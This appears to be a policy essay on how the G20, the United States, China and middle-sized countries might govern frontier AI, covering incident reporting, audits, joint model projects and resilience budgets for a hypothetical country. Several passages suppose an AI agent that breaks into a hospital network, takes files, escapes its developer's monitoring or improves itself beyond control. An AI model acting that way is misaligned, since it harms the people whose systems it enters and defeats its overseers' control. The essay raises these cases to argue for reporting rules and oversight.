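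The developer is the obvious party to report an incident, since it has the agent's logs. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) points out that companies control most of the data on AI failures. But the hospital may notice the intrusion first and not know whether a person or an AI system was responsible. Britain had a similar problem in November, when attackers disrupted its Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said AI tools had helped them, but investigators did not yet know who the attackers were. Victims therefore also need somewhere to report incidents, and their governments need a quick way to ask developers whether an agent was theirs.

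The G20 has no secretariat to collect reports, so each member could name one office to receive them, perhaps its national cybersecurity centre. Chatham House recommends building on such networks and adding diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War's "red phones". Telling Washington and Jakarta at the same time would be safer, because if the company told only Washington, the hospital would depend on American officials to pass the warning on. The United States might object on security grounds, and China would probably want its own companies to report only to Beijing.

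Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, while the EU's code of practice gives AI developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A compact could require a short warning within a day and a full report some weeks later. Such deadlines normally run from when a company discovers the incident, so a company that rarely reads its agents' logs could comply and still warn an affected hospital months late. A deadline would therefore achieve little unless developers were also required to monitor their agents.

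Finally, the parties must decide what stays secret. The hospital needs to know which files the agent took and how to check that the agent is gone, but it doesn't need the model's weights or training methods. The company should also keep the agent's way of breaking in confidential until others have fixed the same weakness. But someone outside the company should be able to review what it withholds. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

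| Question | A text that every G20 member might sign | A text that would help the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| What is an incident? | Serious harm, as each country defines it | Also unauthorised access and escape from monitoring, without proof of harm |
| Who reports? | Developers, voluntarily | Developers, by law; victims can report too |
| To whom? | The developer's own government | That government and the affected country, at the same time |
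| How fast? | "Promptly" | A warning within 24 hours, details later |
| What stays secret? | Whatever the company or its government considers sensitive | Attack methods and trade secrets, subject to outside review |

Because the G20 works by consensus, it would probably adopt the weaker version of the text. That version would still be of some use if the United States and China signed it, because officials in Jakarta would at least know whom to contact in Washington and Beijing.

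### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, already discuss AI without Britain. Their officials first met to do so in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two countries' presidents agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks stopped after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the new dialogue began in September.

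The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described its purpose as a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. This is an easy subject for two rivals because neither has to limit itself. The protocol overlaps with Burnham's fourth guardrail but leaves out the other three. As Bessent described it, it would not cover an agent that escapes from a respected company's laboratory, because no criminal or terrorist would be using the agent.

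Mistrust will make it hard to go further. Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead, and that staying ahead was extremely important. He also wanted to spread American values and practices worldwide. During the same visit, the US government reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, but Chinese officials worried that the conditions of sale, which included testing in the United States, might allow tampering. If the two governments distrust each other over chip inspections, they will be even more careful about letting anyone inspect a frontier model.

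### An American accord and a Chinese organisation

At home, the Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements with companies. Tanner and colleagues point out that Trump's June order on early access to new models expressly rules out mandatory licences and does not mention testing.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the companies signed on 29 September, goes further. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House announced in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

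The accord is voluntary, and auditors may be reluctant to offend a company that pays them. But unlike the Paris Call, it has deadlines and includes Google, Meta and SpaceX. It also overlaps with Burnham's third guardrail. Britain could ask the companies to let their auditors share results with other G20 governments, which would be a smaller request than a new inspection system.

Trump might refuse even that. He posted in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His administration does accept some checks on AI companies if Washington runs them. In return, Britain can offer shared tests, which would give the US government expertise it has not paid for. The American testing institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

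China is building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies later that year. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues described Shanghai as its tentative headquarters, and Chinese officials presented the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. ASEAN's experience with its safety network shows that signing an agreement is only a first step, and there is little public evidence so far that China's organisation tests models or sets rules.

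It may still attract countries that want computers, training and free models more than they want safety rules. In the same month, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. The pooled methods could become a rival to the Network's manual, with different tests for the same risks.

The United States has a larger group for its own approach. In June, at a meeting on supply chains for chips and minerals, it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. A government can join both groups for different benefits. This gives Britain a reason to keep the compact's text narrow, because each additional subject gives the United States or China another reason to prefer its own group.

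### Whether to wait for both powers

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but needs the United States and China to take part. The distribution of computing power supports this view. According to figures from the UN's scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A deal that included neither country would therefore cover at most about a tenth of that capacity.

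Including only the United States or only China would not solve the problem. In March 2026, the best American model was just 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a popular ranking. American companies know they could soon lose their lead if they alone agreed to slow down. Fear of falling behind would also discourage Chinese companies from slowing down first.

Two months earlier, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had put more emphasis on middle powers, observing that they increasingly recognised the need to cooperate and urging Britain to help. One way to cooperate is for willing countries to agree first and let the United States and China join later. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, calls Burnham's plan a "coalition of the willing". It also lists his obstacles: American reservations, Chinese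 ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements within his own camp and a tight timetable.

One argument for starting without the United States and China is that if Britain insists on having both, either can delay the compact or strip it of substance while companies keep automating their research. Another is that starting first would help in bargaining, because countries that already share a reporting form and a set of tests can show the two powers a working system, which is harder to dismiss than a proposal.

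The United States and China may see such a group as a bloc directed against them, or the White House may stop American companies from cooperating with it. An early text may also become harder to change, so China would be joining under rules it had no part in writing. Britain could reduce this problem by inviting Chinese and American scientists to help draft the technical parts, as Singapore did for its research agenda, and by setting a date to revise the text.

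Perhaps neither approach will get far until something goes badly wrong. Chatham House's March report warns that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. If so, a reporting system among willing countries would be worth building even if the United States and China ignored it at first, because in an emergency they could join a tested procedure instead of having to invent one in a few days.

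Krasodomski's condition applies most strongly to the first guardrail. No group of other countries can make developers in California or Hangzhou keep control of a system that improves itself, so a limit on that kind of research needs the support of the American and Chinese governments. The condition applies much less to incident reporting. Britain, Indonesia and Brazil could require any company that sells AI in their countries to report incidents there, and could warn one another without permission from Washington or Beijing.

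Burnham could therefore aim for two texts in Manchester. One would be a short declaration on human control that all G20 members could sign, with a contact office in each country. The other would contain the stricter reporting rules from the right-hand column of the table, for countries willing to put them into law. If the United States or China blocked even the short declaration, Britain could open the second text for signature outside the G20.

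## What a middle-sized country can do: four strategies tested

Britain can offer the G20 a summit and a large testing institute. Most middle-sized countries can offer neither, so they must choose their AI strategy more carefully. They could specialise in something other countries need, bargain as a bloc, build frontier models together, or concentrate on using AI well at home and coping with its failures. A country can combine these strategies, but they compete for the same money, experts and diplomatic goodwill.

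### Specialise in something others need

Small countries gain influence when others need to consult them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) bases its case on past cyber crises, such as the 2017 attack that disrupted hospitals across England. It concludes that countries need technical authority, trusted information and back-channels. It suggests that Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host these back-channels if an AI emergency happens while US-China talks are stalled.

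García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, propose that countries specialise in what each does best and pool their strengths. They base this on scores for seven economies across eleven layers of AI production, such as minerals, chips and models, and seven means of governing AI. The EU and India were strong in governance and weak in production, while Taiwan, which dominates chipmaking, had the opposite pattern.

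They are also open to the objection that rules and standards achieve little if someone else can switch off the system they apply to. In June 2026, the US government gave Anthropic ninety minutes' notice to restrict two models. Even a country with excellent tests for those models would have lost access.

García-Herrero and Dutta argue that the partners should share a modest amount of computing power, enough to keep testing and to move critical services to other models. The partners would still depend on American or Chinese technology, but could keep working while they negotiated.

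Testing is affordable for many countries. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that independent testing and the training of specialists cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million. Developing an industrial speciality is much riskier because, as Chatham House points out, finding a niche in the supply chain takes large investments and a good guess about where AI is heading.

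A country that wants both Washington and Beijing to trust it as a neutral host cannot easily lead a campaign against either.

### Bargain as a bloc

Governments that buy and sell together can put more pressure on a developer than any of them could alone. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on procurement, or 13.6% of the bloc's GDP. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit a fixed share of their purchases in fields such as telecommunications and critical infrastructure, and open these tenders to one another's companies. Most of this money is already in their budgets. The same contracts could require suppliers to report incidents and accept outside testing.

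World Trade Organization rules limit how far governments can favour some foreign suppliers over others, though they allow exceptions for security. Brookings also expects Washington to retaliate, for instance by restricting exports of advanced chips.

Other proposals rely on what these countries sell. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, wants them to pool their strongest positions in the supply chain, including Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory chips and Japanese chipmaking equipment, and bargain for access to frontier models. The research group Forethought thinks a threat to withhold these goods would be credible only if allies were willing to sell chips and equipment to China instead, which it admits is far from what politicians would consider today.

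The record of using control over chip supplies as leverage is discouraging. guywj concedes that even ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines gave Europe almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls, because the United States could retaliate in defence, finance and trade. Using such a position can also destroy it. Liu recalls that South Korea built up its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019.

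guywj replies that nobody has tried to pool these positions, and that trying would be cheap compared with building frontier models. If the coalition fell apart, its members would at least learn this before they had spent hundreds of billions on a joint project. That is a good argument for starting with a bloc, though a failed threat could still damage trade and alliances.

The most ambitious plan, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Members would restrict AI-related trade with non-members. They would respond to dangerous research with sanctions, then a broad embargo, and could treat the most extreme cases as an imminent armed attack.

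The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its people. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea would easily meet the first condition, but they have only about 9% of the world's population. They would need India or several other populous countries, many of which care more about access to AI than about stopping it.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht criticises a plan of this kind by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. He argues that it gives governments no way to back out and richly rewards any member that defects. A bloc that asked only for incident reports would face a much smaller version of this problem, because a country would gain little by leaving.

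### Build frontier models together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized economies develop advanced AI together, so that they don't have to choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind without them. An Oxford research group published the proposal, and its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. Their economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so partners can share an expense that none could easily bear alone.

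They estimate the cost of staying at the frontier by extending past trends:

| Projected cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These figures assume that training costs grow 2.4-fold a year and cluster costs 1.9-fold. Each figure covers a single run or cluster, and a leading company may pay for several in a year. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method has significant limitations, and note that Dario Amodei expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times their own estimate.

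The partners would start far behind in computing power. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. The proposal describes better prospects for talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes anyone who grew up in France or India and now works in California, and it doesn't show how many of them would return if a project invited them.

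American companies are also spending on a much larger scale. Brookings expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in infrastructure for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) gives a higher total even without Oracle. The $5.7 billion cluster in the table would cost less than 1% of either total.

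The comparison is not quite fair in either direction. The companies also have to serve billions of customers, which a joint project would not need to do at first. But a cluster is only one part of a frontier developer. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years:

| Expense | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About three million advanced chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
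| Compensation and subsidies to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing companies, such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Energy, power grids and foreign AI agents | 16 |

Leicht admits that his numbers for computing could be far off. Even so, $125 billion a year would be less than a fifth of what the American companies were investing, and a large group of rich countries could afford it. But he told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he doubted any finance ministry would pay its share of such a speculative project.

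He also thinks a cheaper version would be pointless. If the US withholds its best models and they matter as much as some fear, a model several months behind will not protect a country. If the US doesn't withhold them, importing them costs far less than building a rival. The project would also need American chips, so its members might have to use all their bargaining power to keep buying them.

Sophia Hatz, who helped write the Oxford proposal, defends it on other grounds. In *Access is Not Safety*, she and Andersson Lipcsey argue that customers have no say in how a developer trains and oversees its models, even when their access is reliable. They add that data centres in several countries can now work on the same training run, though nobody has yet shown that the newest methods work at the scale of the largest models. But Europe has only about a tenth of the computing power of the United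 States.

Europe has paid for independence before. It built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. But navigation satellites stay useful for years, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. A joint AI project would have to resemble Airbus rather than Gaia-X, a European cloud project. According to Brookings, Airbus had a company, capital and binding orders from its first customers, while Gaia-X had standards and committees but no product for which anyone was responsible.

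CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes a less ambitious European plan, a non-profit organisation that France, Germany and the European Commission intended to launch in early 2026 to develop more reliable models. Its research could be worthwhile even if the organisation never caught up with the American companies. The plan would also avoid one danger of the larger one, that a new frontier developer might speed up the race. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that joint ownership alone would not make a project put safety first.

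### Put resilience and adoption first

Leicht thinks safety advocates in middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. In his view, foreign regulation worked best when few politicians noticed it. Now the US government defends its companies, and its supporters can dismiss safety rules as a European import. Advocates also lose credibility at home if they ask their governments to use their limited influence on a global mission.

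Leicht would rather they help their own countries prepare. Criminals may use AI against rich countries whose governments have been slow to build defences. Workers may lose their jobs to systems owned by American companies, whose profits other governments cannot easily tax and redistribute. He also worries that states that feel threatened could start wars or cut off chip supplies. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* likewise recommends using AI for specific problems in farming, shipbuilding and healthcare, with safety built in so that people trust it.

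Leicht is too pessimistic about outside pressure. The EU started enforcing its rules for frontier models in August 2026, and he himself calls the safety chapter of its code an effective tool. The Commission has not yet tested whether it could impose a large fine against American opposition. An advocate quoted by BetaKit also reported that people who distrust the US government and favour regulation expect to need help from middle powers, though this evidence is anonymous and second-hand.

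The more serious problem is that national resilience does not make the models themselves safer. A hospital can patch its software and keep paper records, but it cannot stop a developer from losing control of an AI agent. Leicht replies that weak countries have little chance of influencing development now, but might do so later if they first become stronger. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on persuading Washington, but it is a weak argument against an incident-reporting law, which costs little and directly serves the national interest.

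Adopting AI also makes a country more dependent on those who supply it. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested that countries host data centres for American developers in return for access to new models on the same terms as the US market. He thought the offer would have to be about a gigawatt of capacity, built within one to two years. He conceded that the deal would not help if the US government withdrew a model from everyone, as happened in June.

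For that case, Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback. The government should store the model's weights at home, because a website that offers them for download can also disappear, and should regularly practise switching to the model. In July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

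An open-weight fallback can now be quite capable. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. But Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so a country would need the computers as well as the weights.

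### What the landmine treaty shows

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is the best precedent for a ban made without the great powers. Talks under a UN weapons convention required consensus and had produced only modest limits in 1996. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference in Ottawa and surprised his guests by inviting them back to sign a complete ban by the end of the following year. An international coalition of campaigners, which had demanded a ban since 1992, pressed governments to accept.

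Norway hosted the final negotiations on the landmine ban treaty in September 1997. Only governments that supported a ban could take full part, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no state had a veto. The United States wanted an exemption for Korea and a long delay, but the others refused. The United States, Russia and China did not sign the treaty, but 122 countries did that December.

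The landmine ban changed a good deal. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and about forty countries that once made mines have stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. The treaty has no permanent inspectorate, so campaigners publish a yearly report on what each country has done.

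The landmine treaty has also proved fragile. Casualties rose again with the wars in Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar, and the United States gave Ukraine mines in 2024. By early 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had left the treaty because they feared Russia. Finland's president helped initiate the Nordic call on AI that September.

A similar ban on dangerous AI models would be much harder to achieve. Dozens of countries made landmines, so each one that stopped reduced the supply. Most frontier AI developers are in just two countries, and both could stay out of a ban. Clearing minefields also protects a country's own people whatever the United States does, but a ban on frontier training achieves nothing in a country where nobody does it.

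Mines are also easier to recognise than dangerous AI models. Soldiers and doctors knew what mines did, but a model's dangerous abilities may stay hidden until a tester finds the right prompt, and its developer may never release the model. Some mines cost only a few dollars and no major industry depended on them, whereas frontier AI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year and governments expect it to make them richer and stronger.

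Middle-sized countries could still copy the method for rules that work within their own borders. A host could set a date for an agreement on incident reporting, invite only governments willing to write it into law, and let them decide by majority.

### A choice for a country of 25 million

A hypothetical country has 25 million people, no frontier AI developer and a testing institute with thirty staff. It can spend $200 million a year on AI policy, or $8 per person. Few foreign testers speak its main language. Its hospitals and power companies use American AI models and some very old software.

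Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely core group for a joint frontier project. If this country joined them, the group would have about 545 million people. If the members divided the costs by population, this country would pay 4.6%.

| Strategy | What it would buy | What it would cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Tests in its own language and a useful role in joint testing | About $45 million a year | Developers withhold their newest models |
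| Join a bloc | Incident reports and contract terms it could not get alone | About $15 million a year, plus any losses from retaliation | A partner makes a separate deal with Washington |
| Build frontier models jointly | Access to a shared model and a small say in its training | About $950 million for one cluster at 2028 prices, or $23 billion for Leicht's full project | The project falls behind or cannot buy chips |
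| Put resilience and adoption first | Safer public services and a fallback model | About $140 million a year | No influence over how developers train their models |

The first, second and fourth strategies together cost exactly $200 million a year. The full frontier project would cost this country about $5.7 billion a year, nearly 29 times its entire budget, so it should decline to help pay for such a project. It could instead offer researchers or a site with cheap electricity in return for access.

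Resilience should get most of the money because a country can build it without anyone's permission, and it also helps against human attackers. The government could spend $90 million a year on replacing old software and practising for failures, and $50 million on computers that can run an open-weight model for essential services. The institute would get $40 million, and another $5 million would go to adapting a model to the national language. The institute should test the products that local hospitals use and share the results with neighbours that speak the same language.

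The remaining $15 million would pay for an office that receives incident reports and for diplomats who try to agree with other countries on a common reporting form and common contract terms. The country should stay out of any threat to withhold chips or equipment. It makes neither, so it would add nothing to the threat but could still suffer retaliation.

The choice would change if the US government withheld frontier models from its allies for many months. A joint project might then be worth a much larger budget, provided bigger partners had already committed money and secured the chips. The cut-off in June 2026 lasted 19 days, and during another of that length this country could switch its hospitals to the stored model and wait.
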